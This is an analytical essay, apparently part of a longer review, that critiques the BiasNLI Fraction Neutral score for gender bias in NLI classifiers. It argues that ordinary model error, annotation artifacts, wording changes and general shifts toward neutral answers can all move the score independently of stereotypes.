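Two other models from the same set closely resemble the invented example. A Japanese BERT that reads text character by character has an FN of 0.485, and a Chinese BERT has 0.492. The Japanese model answers entailment on 59% of the pro-stereotypical pairs and contradiction on 44% of the anti-stereotypical ones, so most of its errors follow the stereotype. The Chinese model answers contradiction on 56% of the pro-stereotypical pairs and 51% of the anti-stereotypical ones, and hardly ever answers entailment. Someone who saw only the two scores would think the models were equally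 biased.

One wrong label replaced the other in a real test of a prompted language model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, gave Llama-3.1 the first 1,000 BiasNLI pairs and reported the probability of each label. They then applied Self-Debiasing, a method that asks the model to explain which answers rest on invalid assumptions before it chooses one.

| Llama-3.1 | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
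|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17.4% | 81.8% | 0.8% |
| With Self-Debiasing | 0.6% | 75.9% | 23.5% |

The model did slightly worse in the neutral column, but its errors changed almost completely, from nearly all entailment to nearly all contradiction. It is impossible to say whether this made the model more or less stereotyped, because Lin and colleagues do not separate the pairs by stereotype. The first 1,000 pairs may also cover very few occupations, because the file was built from word lists.

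Changing the sentences can also change the score. Selvam and colleagues added a clause such as "who came in the afternoon" to the subject of both sentences in each pair. The clause gives no information about anyone's gender, but ALBERT's neutral share rose from 44.81% to 60.85%. The share for RoBERTa trained on SNLI nearly doubled, from 15.25% to 30.26%, which took it from below a larger RoBERTa to well above it. If FN measured only the link between occupation and gender, adding this clause should not change the models' ranking. The experiment shows that the score is fragile, but Selvam and colleagues report only neutral shares for these tests, so we can't tell whether the errors that disappeared were stereotyped, and q remains unknown.

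The score can never rise as the threshold rises, because any neutral probability above 0.7 is also above 0.5. A drop between thresholds is therefore not in itself evidence of bias, although the survey *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) treats BERT's drop between 0.5 and 0.7 that way. If a model gave neutral a probability of 0.6 on every pair, regardless of gender, its score would drop from 1 to 0 between those thresholds.

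When Lin and colleagues tested Llama-3.2, it gave neutral a probability of only 0.3%, which by the usual reading would make it one of the most biased models anyone has tested. They concluded instead that the model was almost unable to do the task, which is probably the sensible reading, and concentrated on Llama-3.1. Yet when one of their methods raised Llama-3.1's neutral probability from 81.8% to 99.1%, they credited the method with ruling out "stereotype-driven reasoning errors". They attributed the missing neutral answers to incompetence in one model and to stereotypes in the other, but nothing in the neutral score itself supports that distinction.

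## Did the original authors rule out ordinary error?

Near the end of their paper, Dev and colleagues ask whether the non-neutral answers "are simply model errors" and give two reasons for thinking they are not. First, the classifiers get almost 90% of SNLI's own test pairs right but label only about 40% of the gender pairs neutral, a gap that looks too large for ordinary error. Second, removing a randomly chosen direction from the word vectors hardly changes the score, but removing the direction that separates "he" from "she" raises it.

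The first reply shows that the gender pairs are unusually hard for these classifiers, but not why. The second holds for some models but not for BERT. The he–she experiment is better evidence than either, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

### Is a gap of fifty points too large for ordinary error?

SNLI test results rule out one explanation other than bias, that the classifiers are just bad at recognizing neutral pairs. The test set has about 9,800 pairs, of which about 3,200 are neutral. The GloVe classifier got 13% of the whole set wrong. Even if all those mistakes were on neutral pairs, it would still have labeled 60% of the neutral pairs correctly. By the same reasoning, BERT must have got at least 70% of them right. Both labeled only about 40% of the gender pairs correctly, so Dev and colleagues are right that the usual error rate doesn't fully explain the scores.

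The cause of a low Fraction Neutral (FN) score need not be gender. Accuracy on SNLI's test set measures how well a classifier handles new sentences like those it was trained on, and BiasNLI sentences are different. FN can also change while SNLI accuracy stays almost the same. When Dev and colleagues altered BERT's word vectors and fine-tuned it again, FN rose from 0.397 to 0.526, while SNLI test accuracy went from 90.22% to 90.23%.

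Other tests show similar collapses where no social group is involved. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took sentences from SNLI's training set and replaced one word or short phrase in each, so that premise and hypothesis differed at a single point, as they do in BiasNLI. For example, a man holding a saxophone became a man holding an electric guitar. Estimated human accuracy was higher on the new pairs (94.1%) than on SNLI's own (87.7%). But the accuracy of a decomposable attention model with GloVe vectors, a close relative of the one Dev and colleagues tested, fell from 84.7% on SNLI to 51.9% on the new pairs.

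| Kind of replacement | Example | Usual right label | Accuracy of decomposable attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | entailment | 97.5% |
| Colors | red, blue | contradiction | 85.0% |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | contradiction | 31.7% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | contradiction | 15.2% |
| Ordinal numbers | fifth, 16th | contradiction | 2.1% |

The errors on ordinal numbers in the last row do not suggest prejudice. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the model confuses words whose vectors are close together. It recognized 46.2% of the contradictions between words with a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6, but only 20.2% when the similarity was above 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. A stereotyped answer about drivers and men could arise in a similar way if "driver" and "man" are close in the embedding. The mechanism can therefore be real and still produce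 many mistakes unrelated to stereotypes.

The comparison shows how far accuracy can fall when one word changes, but only 47 of the 8,193 new pairs are neutral, too few to show how often a classifier misses a neutral pair.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives a more direct reason to expect too few neutral answers. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the hypothesis. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, but it labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, about twice as much as that. It could do so because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label in their wording. Neutral hypotheses tend to be long, with a median length of nine words, counting punctuation marks as words, and often add a modifier such as "tall" or "sad" or a purpose such as "to help provide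 for her family". About half of the hypotheses with five words or fewer are entailments.

"The man ate a bagel" is only five words long and has no modifier or purpose clause, so it lacks the usual marks of a neutral hypothesis in SNLI. A classifier that relied on those marks would predict neutral too rarely, regardless of who ate the bagel. Classifiers do seem to rely on them. When Gururangan and colleagues kept only the test pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, the accuracy of the decomposable attention model fell from 84.7% to 69.4%.

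The nationality pairs are just as short and repetitive as the gender pairs, yet the GloVe classifier labeled about 76% of them neutral, so short, repetitive sentences alone don't force the score down to 40%. But every nationality hypothesis keeps the premise's noun and contains a modifier, as in "the French person", and modifiers are one of the clues for the neutral label. The gap between the two tests could therefore come from gender, grammar, or both.

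A control set would help separate these possibilities. It would use the same template with two nouns that imply no social group and do not exclude each other, such as "The customer ate a bagel" and "The neighbor ate a bagel." If a classifier labeled 90% of the control pairs neutral but only 40% of the gender pairs, the first reply would be convincing. If it labeled only 45% of the control pairs neutral, gender would explain little of the low score on the gender pairs. Dev and colleagues don't report such a test.

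### What did SNLI's annotators count as neutral?

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and one in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but are neutral if they may describe different ones. Neither assumption works for every pair. Always assuming a single event would make a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradict one about having a sandwich for lunch, while never assuming it would limit contradictions to sweeping general claims.

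SNLI follows the first rule, which feels natural with photo captions because the premise and hypothesis both had to describe the same photo. A worker who read that a dog was lying in the grass could safely assume it was the most prominent dog in the picture and write a contradiction about that dog. Glockner and colleagues explain that when two sentences differ in one word and the two words exclude each other, SNLI treats the pair as a contradiction, while older entailment datasets would have labeled it neutral.

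| Pair | If both sentences describe one event | If they may describe different events |
|---|---|---|
| The president visited Alabama. / The president visited Mississippi. | contradiction | neutral |
| The accountant ate a bagel. / The man ate a bagel. | neutral | neutral |
| The surgeon ate a bagel. / The girl ate a bagel. | arguably contradiction | neutral |

The accountant can be a man, so neutral is the right label under either rule, as it is for most BiasNLI pairs. The exceptions are the one sixth of gender pairs that contain "girl", which can mean a child. A classifier that treated "girl" as meaning a child and applied SNLI's rule strictly could lose up to 17 points of FN without any stereotype about women's jobs. Dev and colleagues assigned the neutral label by rule and don't report checking it with human annotators.

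The convention also affects what a classifier learns. In SNLI, a new noun in an otherwise similar sentence often signals contradiction, and a classifier may apply that pattern to sentences where the two nouns are compatible. Something like this happened in the original SNLI paper, where Bowman and colleagues trained a neural network on SNLI and tested it on SICK, an older set of sentence pairs with the same three labels. Its accuracy was 46.7%, against 77.6% on SNLI, and it labeled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradiction than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues thought subtle differences in how the two labeling tasks were presented might explain this. The 2015 network is weaker than BERT, but it had the same training data, and SICK was not designed to measure stereotypes.

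The instructions also leave room for the opposite mistake, because workers were supposed to use both the caption and "what you know about the world". A simple classifier quickly learned from the resulting pairs that "playing" entails "outside", because most of the scenes are outdoors. That conclusion is likely but doesn't necessarily follow. If a classifier also treats "nurse" as entailing "woman", it does follow a stereotype, but it may have learned to treat likely conclusions as entailed from harmless captions about children in parks.

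MultiNLI draws on text such as government documents, which have no photo to show what scene a sentence describes. Williams and colleagues doubted that anyone could write explicit rules about whether two sentences describe the same event that untrained annotators would understand, so they arrived at their instructions by trial and error. Classifiers trained on the two corpora may therefore have learned slightly different criteria for contradiction, which could explain some of the difference between their FN scores.

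Neutral is also the label people agree on least. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in a costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding one. Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction.

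Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, argue that the neutral label covers two different situations. The annotator may find no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction (a true neutral), or strong reasons for both, usually because the sentence has two readings (a conflicting neutral). They know of no dataset whose annotators were asked why they chose neutral, so they infer the difference indirectly, from how much the annotators disagree.

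If they are right, BiasNLI tests only a small and unusually clear-cut part of what classifiers learned to label neutral. Its pairs replace one description of a person with another and are meant to be truly neutral. In SNLI, a neutral hypothesis more often adds a detail that the premise lacks, such as a stick for the dogs to catch. A classifier could do well on added details and badly on replaced descriptions, and its overall SNLI accuracy would not show the difference.

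### What does removing a direction do?

The second reply depends on an operation called projection. Dev and colleagues subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and scale the result to length 1. The resulting vector, g, points in the direction that separates the two words. They then change every word vector w in the vocabulary to

w′ = w − (w · g) g,

where w · g is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It measures how far w extends along g, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

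In two dimensions, take g = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, 1). Their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so w′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of w′ and g is zero, so w′ has no component in the direction of g.

After the projection, "he" and "she" have identical vectors, because they differed only along g. Other gendered words move closer together but usually don't coincide. Dev and colleagues compared g with a gender direction computed from a longer list of word pairs and found a similarity of 0.76 for GloVe, where 1 means the same direction. So some information about gender probably remains elsewhere in the vectors.

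As a control, they replace g with a random direction and average the results over several tries. If any small change to the vectors made the score change a lot, the he–she result would mean little.

| Vectors changed | FN before | Gender direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.394 | 0.519 (+31.7%) | 0.405 (+2.8%) |
| ELMo, first layer only | 0.391 | 0.502 (+28.4%) | 0.402 (+2.8%) |
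| ELMo, all three layers | 0.391 | 0.419 (+7.2%) | 0.412 (+5.4%) |
| BERT, at test time only | 0.397 | 0.371 (−6.5%) | 0.388 (−2.3%) |
| BERT, during fine-tuning and testing | 0.397 | 0.526 (+32.4%) | 0.296 (−25.4%) |

The percentages are relative to the starting score, so GloVe's 31.7% is a rise of 12.5 percentage points. The first layer of ELMo and the part of BERT that the researchers changed both give each word or piece of a word one vector, regardless of the sentence. For all three layers of ELMo, where a word's vector depends on its sentence, they first averaged each word's vectors over a million sentences and looked for a gender direction in the averages.

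### Do the random directions rule out ordinary error?

A score that stays the same when the vectors change slightly is not an accident of their exact values, but ordinary error can be just as stable. A classifier that had learned to predict contradiction whenever the subject of a sentence changes would still do so after losing one of GloVe's 300 dimensions, and its FN would stay equally low. Removing random directions could expose haphazard errors, but not systematic errors unrelated to gender.

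The control is also weaker than it looks, because removing a random direction from a 300-dimensional vector takes away, on average, only 1/300 of its squared length. Removing the he–she direction erases the whole difference between two very common words. A fairer control would remove the direction between two common words unrelated to gender, such as "cat" and "dog". It would show whether removing any meaningful direction raises the score, or only removing one related to gender.

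When all three layers of ELMo are changed, FN rises by 7.2% for the gender direction and 5.4% for random ones, so the random control reproduces most of the effect. Random directions also raise the stricter threshold score, the share of pairs with a neutral probability above 0.7, from 0.063 to 0.115, while the gender direction raises it only to 0.079. Dev and colleagues rightly conclude that this version of the method doesn't work, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with their later statement that random perturbations have a "fairly insignificant" effect.

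When BERT was fine-tuned with random directions removed, its FN fell from 0.397 to 0.296, below the one third expected from guessing. Dev and colleagues say that the random directions "have negligible effect", but this fall of 10 points is not much smaller than the rise of 13 points that they attribute to removing gender. If a lower FN always meant more bias, removing random directions would have made BERT considerably more gender-biased.

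The missing direction itself is unlikely to be the cause, because in BERT's 768 dimensions it carries about 0.13% of a vector's squared length on average. The additional training is a more likely cause. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second.

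The large variation occurred mainly when every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise but the premise did not entail it. BiasNLI pairs are similar because they share every word except the subject and are never entailments. Dev and colleagues give a single baseline score for BERT, with no range across training runs. If that run happened to score high, the average after random projections could be lower even if none of the directions mattered. McCoy and colleagues didn't test BiasNLI, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the result better than "negligible" does.

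The same doubt applies less strongly to GloVe and ELMo. Dev and colleagues trained a new classifier on the altered vectors in those experiments too, so each comparison is between separately trained classifiers. But their random results stayed within about one point of the baseline for GloVe and for ELMo's first layer, which suggests that retraining alone changes little there.

The failed control may make the he–she result for BERT look stronger. If retraining tends to lower FN to about 0.30, then 0.526 is 23 points above the proper comparison, not 13. But the average over random directions doesn't show how much the individual scores vary. A score of 0.526 would be strong evidence that the gender direction is special if those scores all lay near 0.30, but it would hardly stand out if they ranged from 0.15 to 0.50.

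### What does the he–she result support?

Dev and colleagues found that removing the gender direction from GloVe and from ELMo's first layer raised FN by 11 to 13 points, while removing random directions raised it by about one. Because they changed the vectors experimentally, the result is evidence that some of the non-neutral answers very probably depended on information in the gender direction. If those answers were ordinary errors that had nothing to do with gender, removing that direction would be unlikely to raise FN so much more than removing a random one.

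The projection removed only about a fifth of GloVe's wrong answers, lowering the non-neutral share from 60.6% to 48.1%. The reduction was similar for ELMo's first layer and for the retrained BERT. The other four fifths could come from gender information that the projection missed, from stereotypes in SNLI, or from ordinary error. Dev and colleagues mention the first two as sources of what they call "residual bias", but they don't mention ordinary error.

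A prediction can also depend on gender without following a stereotype. SNLI's contradictions include gender flips, which may have taught a classifier that a new gender word means contradiction. With "he" and "she" identical, the classifier would have more difficulty learning this pattern, so it might predict fewer contradictions for men and women alike. FN would then rise even if the classifier had never linked any occupation with either gender. A breakdown of the disappearing errors by label and stereotype would settle this, but the published tables give only neutral scores.

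Dev and colleagues do examine a particular wrong label in one case. For nationality pairs that combine "rude" with "Iraqi", the average entailment probability fell from 99.3% to 62.9% after they removed a nationality direction from GloVe. This is closer to what the objection calls for, because it concerns one wrong answer about one group, but the number still needs a comparison. If pairs that combine "nice" with "Iraqi" had an equally high entailment probability, the problem would be how the classifier handles the word "Iraqi", not an association between Iraqis and rudeness.

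The removal doesn't always raise FN. When Dev and colleagues removed the he–she direction from an already fine-tuned BERT, at test time only, FN fell slightly. The classifier had learned to use vectors that contained this direction, so removing it may have disrupted the later layers. For ELMo's first layer, removing a nationality direction lowered the nationality score from 0.776 to 0.745, and removing religion directions lowered the religion score from 0.651 to 0.572. One explanation they offer is that the projection distorts the vectors and the results revert toward the mean. Earlier in the paper, they attribute a rise in FN after random projections to damage to ELMo's vectors. If damage can either raise or lower FN, a change in FN is not reliable evidence of bias until a control has ruled out damage. They report random controls only for gender.

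### What happens when only the wording changes?

Changing the sentences and leaving the classifiers alone avoids the problem of retraining. Selvam and colleagues did this with five NLI classifiers, on the reasoning that a good measure of gender bias should hardly change if the occupations and gender words stay the same. They made two changes to the wording, each applied to both sentences of every pair:

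- They added a clause after the subject: "The doctor, who came in the afternoon, bought a coat."
- They negated the verb: "The doctor did not buy a bagel."

The right label is still neutral in each case. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each classifier labeled neutral.

| Classifier | Original | With clause | With negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 51.32 | 60.84 | 62.63 |
| ALBERT | 44.81 | 60.85 | 45.76 |
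| ELMo with decomposable attention | 41.64 | 40.43 | 13.40 |
| Large RoBERTa trained on WANLI, a newer inference corpus | 16.81 | 15.69 | 10.45 |
| RoBERTa trained on SNLI | 15.25 | 30.26 | 20.04 |

Negation lowered the ELMo-based classifier's score by 28 points, more than twice the largest gain from the he–she projection in the original experiments. It raised DistilRoBERTa's score by 11 points. With the original wording, the ELMo-based classifier looked much less biased than the RoBERTa trained on SNLI, scoring 26 points higher, but with negation it scored almost 7 points lower. The added clause moved ALBERT from second place into a near tie for first, 0.01 points ahead of DistilRoBERTa.

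The preprint of Selvam and colleagues' paper mistakenly describes the ELMo result as a reduction in bias. The version published in the proceedings of ACL, a major conference on language processing, repeats the mistake in both the introduction and the results.

The clues that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI may explain some of these changes. Long hypotheses are often neutral, and the clause roughly doubles the length of "The man bought a coat," which fits the large rises for ALBERT and for the RoBERTa trained on SNLI. Negative words such as "no" and "never" are strong signs of contradiction, which fits the collapse of the ELMo-based classifier. But the clause did not improve that classifier's score, and negation slightly improved the score of the RoBERTa trained on SNLI, so classifiers trained on the same corpus evidently rely on different clues.

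Wording may change how strongly a classifier applies a stereotype, and some of the movement would then reflect real differences in bias. Selvam and colleagues assume it does not, and the neutral percentages alone can't test that assumption. Still, the experiment shows that a single FN score can't be read as the amount of gender bias in a model, since the wording "did not" can change the score by more than removing the gender direction did.

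They also tested how much the choice of occupations affects the scores. They rebuilt the test 100 times, each time using a random 10% of the 164 occupations (about 16). The ranges of scores for ALBERT, DistilRoBERTa and the ELMo-based classifier overlapped considerably. When they used 25% or 50% of the occupations, the scores varied less, but the ranges still overlapped.

Selvam and colleagues treat the overlap as a sign that the ranking could change with the word list. The sign is indirect, because scores on the same draw may rise and fall together. If a set of easy occupations helps all three classifiers equally, their ranges can overlap while their order stays the same. Counting the draws in which the order changed would answer the question directly. The experiment does show that the scores are less precise than a sample of two million pairs would suggest, because the pairs all come from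 164 occupations, and pairs that share an occupation are not independent evidence.

The paper, which Dev co-wrote, ends by calling for benchmarks that measure the intended bias "without being affected by model errors and other non-social biases". This is very close to the objection the original paper dismissed three years earlier.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) ran a similar experiment at about the same time in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on 80,000 SNLI pairs and wrote three versions of the BiasNLI template, one in the passive ("A bagel was eaten by an accountant"), one in the present tense, and one with "the" instead of "a". A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the rewordings beforehand.

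Their measure was the neutral share for female words minus the neutral share for male words. With the original template it was −0.114, so the model labeled pairs with female words neutral less often, by 11.4 percentage points. With the template in the passive it was 0.175, so the model labeled pairs with male words neutral less often, by 17.5 points. Changing the template to the passive would therefore reverse a reader's conclusion about whether the model draws more unsupported conclusions about women or men.

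Averaged over the three rewordings, the difference was 0.028, which Seshadri and colleagues report as a 75% reduction from the original. That average is misleading because it combines differences that point in opposite directions. The standard deviation across templates was 0.171, larger than the original difference. One model and three rewordings are too few to say how often such reversals happen, but a single reversal is enough to show that a gender gap on this test can depend on whether a sentence is active ("The accountant ate the bagel") or passive ("The bagel was eaten by the accountant").

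## What does a higher score after debiasing show?

Researchers mostly use FN to compare a model before and after debiasing. A higher score afterward may not be due only to weaker stereotypes, because FN also rises if debiasing makes the classifier more likely to answer neutral in general. Comparing two scores from the same sentences may be safer than relying on one, since both should have the same flaws, but it doesn't rule out this change in the classifier.

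In a typical experiment, researchers alter a pretrained model such as BERT to weaken its links between gender words and occupations. They then fine-tune it on SNLI or MNLI, run the resulting classifier on BiasNLI, and report NN, FN and often T:0.7 beside its accuracy on ordinary tasks. For comparison, they fine-tune and test an unaltered copy in the same way. The score reflects the fine-tuning as well as the debiasing, and He and colleagues warn that a debiased model can relearn social biases while learning a task.

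### How a shift toward neutral raises the score

Suppose a debiasing method does nothing except add a constant b to the neutral score z_N on every sentence pair. The softmax function then gives neutral a larger share of the probability and shrinks the other two shares in proportion. The ratio between those two stays the same, because

p_E / p_C = exp(z_E − z_C)

does not contain z_N. With b = 1, the two driver pairs from the GloVe classifier change as follows:

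| Pair | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | p_E / p_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| driver, man: before | 0.497 | 0.238 | 0.264 | 1.88 |
| driver, man: after | 0.353 | 0.459 | 0.188 | 1.88 |
| driver, woman: before | 0.040 | 0.306 | 0.654 | 0.06 |
| driver, woman: after | 0.026 | 0.545 | 0.429 | 0.06 |

FN for these two pairs rises from 0 to 1, and NN from 0.272 to 0.502. Yet the classifier still gives entailment nearly twice the probability of contradiction for the man, and contradiction about sixteen times the probability of entailment for the woman. Someone who sees only the labels would see fewer stereotyped answers, but also fewer correct entailments and contradictions on other pairs. A large enough b makes the classifier always answer neutral.

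Overall accuracy may not reveal a moderate shift toward neutral answers. On a test with equal numbers of each label, a classifier might get 91% of entailments, 91% of contradictions and 85% of neutral pairs right. If the shift changes these to 88%, 88% and 91%, the average is still 89%. Accuracy by label would reveal the change, and so would testing the classifier on gender pairs whose right answer is not neutral.

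Separate results for pro- and anti-stereotypical pairs show whether the errors that disappeared followed the stereotype or went against it. But if nearly all of a model's errors followed the stereotype before debiasing, a general shift toward neutral would also remove mostly stereotyped errors, so the split alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

### A gain in confidence but hardly any in FN

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, trained BERT further on news commentary. Their method pushes the vectors of stereotyped words such as "nurse" to be perpendicular to the average vectors of gender words, in every layer. A second term in the training objective penalizes changes to the vectors in sentences that contain gender words, to preserve what BERT already knows. They then fine-tuned on MNLI and got these results, in percent:

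| BERT | MNLI accuracy | NN | FN | T:0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 80.8 | 82.3 | 96.4 | 83.2 |
| Earlier projection method | 80.8 | 85.5 | 97.3 | 88.3 |
| Their method | 80.7 | 87.8 | 96.8 | 89.3 |
| Their method with random words | 80.5 | 85.8 | 96.4 | 87.0 |

The new method scores higher than the older projection on NN and T:0.7 but lower on FN, where it gains only 0.4 points. Untreated BERT already labeled 96.4% of the pairs neutral, so FN had little room to rise. Most of the improvement probably came from higher confidence on pairs that the classifier already labeled correctly. This could be real progress, since a stereotype can still affect the probabilities when the label is neutral. To find out, we would need to know which wrong label lost probability on which pairs.

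The control in the last row makes it harder to attribute the gain to debiasing. Kaneko and Bollegala mixed the gender words and the stereotyped words together and drew both of the method's word lists from the mixture at random. NN still rose by 3.5 points, compared with 5.5 for the proper lists, and T:0.7 rose by 3.8, compared with 6.1. The control is imperfect, because a random draw from those words can still separate some occupations from some gender words. But it reproduces more than 60% of each gain without targeting the right associations.

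### Does MABEL reduce bias or teach inference?

MABEL, the method of He and colleagues, uses about 134,000 entailment pairs from SNLI and MNLI that contain gender words. A program copies each pair with the genders swapped. Training pulls the vectors of each premise and its hypothesis together, and a separate "alignment" term makes the original pair and its swapped copy equally similar. He and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on SNLI and compared it with untreated BERT and three other debiasing methods:

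| Model | NN | FN | T:0.7 | Standard deviation of FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.799 | 0.879 | 0.798 | 0.05 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.793 | 0.911 | 0.788 | 0.04 |
| Context-Debias | 0.858 | 0.906 | 0.857 | 0.05 |
| FairFil | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.845 | 0.07 |
| MABEL | 0.900 | 0.977 | 0.935 | 0.01 |

Context-Debias is Kaneko and Bollegala's method. Each score is an average over three runs. The FN gains of the three older methods are smaller than the standard deviation of BERT's runs, so they could easily be noise. MABEL's FN gain of almost 10 points is about twice that standard deviation, and its other two scores also improve.

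However, MABEL is trained on inference data before fine-tuning, which might raise FN by itself. To check this, He and colleagues tested SimCSE, a similar method that trains on entailment pairs without swapping genders. SimCSE reached an FN of 0.951, compared with 0.983 for MABEL and 0.879 for BERT. It therefore achieved about 70% of MABEL's gain over BERT in FN without any gender balancing, but only about a quarter of the gain in NN and T:0.7. The test supports their conclusion that training on inference data doesn't explain all of MABEL's improvement, but it explains more of the gain in FN than in the other two scores.

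He and colleagues also trained MABEL on other kinds of sentence pairs. With entailment pairs from SNLI, FN was 0.973, and with neutral pairs it was 0.945. With contradiction pairs it was only 0.723, well below untreated BERT. A method built to balance the genders can therefore greatly lower the score if it teaches the model that contradictory sentences are similar. They describe the differences between these versions as differences in "language retention", although their main results treat the same score as a measure of fairness.

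The same ambiguity appears when they remove terms from the training objective. Without the term that pulls premise and hypothesis together, FN falls from 0.983 to 0.884, which they attribute to lost knowledge about sentences. Without the alignment term, it falls to 0.890, which they attribute to lost fairness. Both explanations are plausible, but they are based on what each term was designed to do, since the two falls in FN look the same.

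The stronger evidence for MABEL comes from the WinoBias coreference test, which reports scores for pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences separately. In the harder half of the test, MABEL raised the F1 score on anti-stereotypical sentences from 54.0 to 61.2, while the score on pro-stereotypical sentences fell from 86.6 to 84.9. In the easier half, the anti-stereotypical score rose from 82.2 to 92.8 and the pro-stereotypical score from 94.7 to 96.2. Most of the improvement was on sentences where a stereotype would cause mistakes, as one would expect if the stereotype had weakened.

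### Testing pairs that should not be neutral

*OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of debiasing that goes too far. A GloVe classifier correctly assigns a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" entails "A woman sold a watch." After projection removes the gender direction, that probability drops to 16% and the classifier predicts neutral. A move toward neutral always improves the score on BiasNLI, but here neutral is the wrong answer.

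Their alternative, OSCaR, rotates word vectors within the plane formed by a gender direction and an occupation direction, instead of deleting the gender direction. The rotation makes the two directions perpendicular and leaves the rest of each vector unchanged. To check whether valid gender information survives, Dev and colleagues built the Sentence Inference Retention Test (SIRT). In one half, the correct label is entailment, as in "The lady bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel". The other half replaces "woman" with "man", so the correct label is contradiction if both sentences describe the same event. Each half has about 47,000 pairs. A few are doubtful, because "girl" is also supposed to entail "woman".

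The table gives percentages, and F1 on SNLI's test set measures ordinary performance. INLP repeats the projection 35 times, removing a different direction each time. For RoBERTa, the researchers applied it only to the first layer.

| Model and method | FN | Correct entailments | Correct contradictions | SNLI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, untreated | 29.6 | 96.7 | 88.8 | 87.3 |
| GloVe, projection | 39.7 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 87.1 |
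| GloVe, INLP | 53.9 | 79.3 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| GloVe, OSCaR | 41.4 | 91.1 | 75.9 | 86.9 |
| RoBERTa, untreated | 32.1 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| RoBERTa, projection | 41.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa, INLP | 44.0 | 97.1 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa, OSCaR | 58.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |

INLP raises GloVe's FN score by 24 points, far more than any other method, but correct contradictions fall by 25 points and correct entailments by 17. SNLI F1 falls by only 1.4 points, so a paper that reported only FN and ordinary task performance would have missed most of the damage. INLP may still have reduced stereotyping, since a classifier that barely distinguishes men from women can't easily apply a gender stereotype.

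The RoBERTa result for OSCaR is much more convincing. FN rises by almost 27 points while both SIRT scores improve slightly, which a general shift toward neutral would not do. However, the table gives no range across training runs. SIRT also contains no occupations, so OSCaR could have changed how the classifier handles occupation words in general. A test with pairs such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The person ate a bagel", where the correct label is entailment, would show whether it did.

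None of the three papers reports every check that would help:

| Paper | Overall NLI performance | Accuracy by label on ordinary NLI data | Gender pairs with another right answer | Pro- and anti-stereotypical results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and Bollegala | MNLI | no | no | no |
| OSCaR, Dev and colleagues | SNLI | no | yes | no |
| MABEL, He and colleagues | MNLI, from separately trained classifiers | no | no | coreference only |

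### What do recent papers claim?

Recent papers still use neutral predictions as evidence that debiasing worked, though not always through FN itself. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* reports the original scores after fine-tuning on SNLI and calls its improvement on BiasNLI "relatively limited". Lin and colleagues, whose method sets selected neurons in the model's final layer to a fixed value, drew a stronger conclusion. They took a rise in neutral probability to show that the method rules out stereotyped reasoning.

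Lin and colleagues report question-answering accuracy separately for ambiguous questions and for questions whose context settles the answer. In three sets of questions, the method behind their best BiasNLI result raised accuracy on the ambiguous ones by 4 to 16 points and lowered it on the others by 2 to 5. Part of the gain could therefore come from the model giving fewer definite answers overall. The losses are small next to the gains, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but BiasNLI has nothing like the second kind of question, so it cannot reveal any such loss.

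In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) do not score models by their share of neutral answers. They swap the gender words in news text, have a larger model rewrite the sentences with more context, and fine-tune smaller models on the result. Their inference score is the difference between male and female samples, ideally zero. Their method did about as well on that score as plain gender swapping for BERT and GPT-2, so they claim no advantage for it there. A shift toward neutral answers could still shrink the difference, because the model would give fewer wrong answers of any kind.

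*Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* gives a reason to keep using inference tests in debiasing work. In its experiments, scores based on word probabilities generally changed more after debiasing, but inference tests were more likely to detect categories of stereotype that the debiasing had not sufficiently reduced.

### When is a rise in FN informative?

FN is practical because it needs no paid annotators and works with any three-label classifier. He and colleagues ran some of their experiments on a random sample of only 10,000 pairs. The score also separated their debiasing methods more clearly than a test based on occupations in biographies did.

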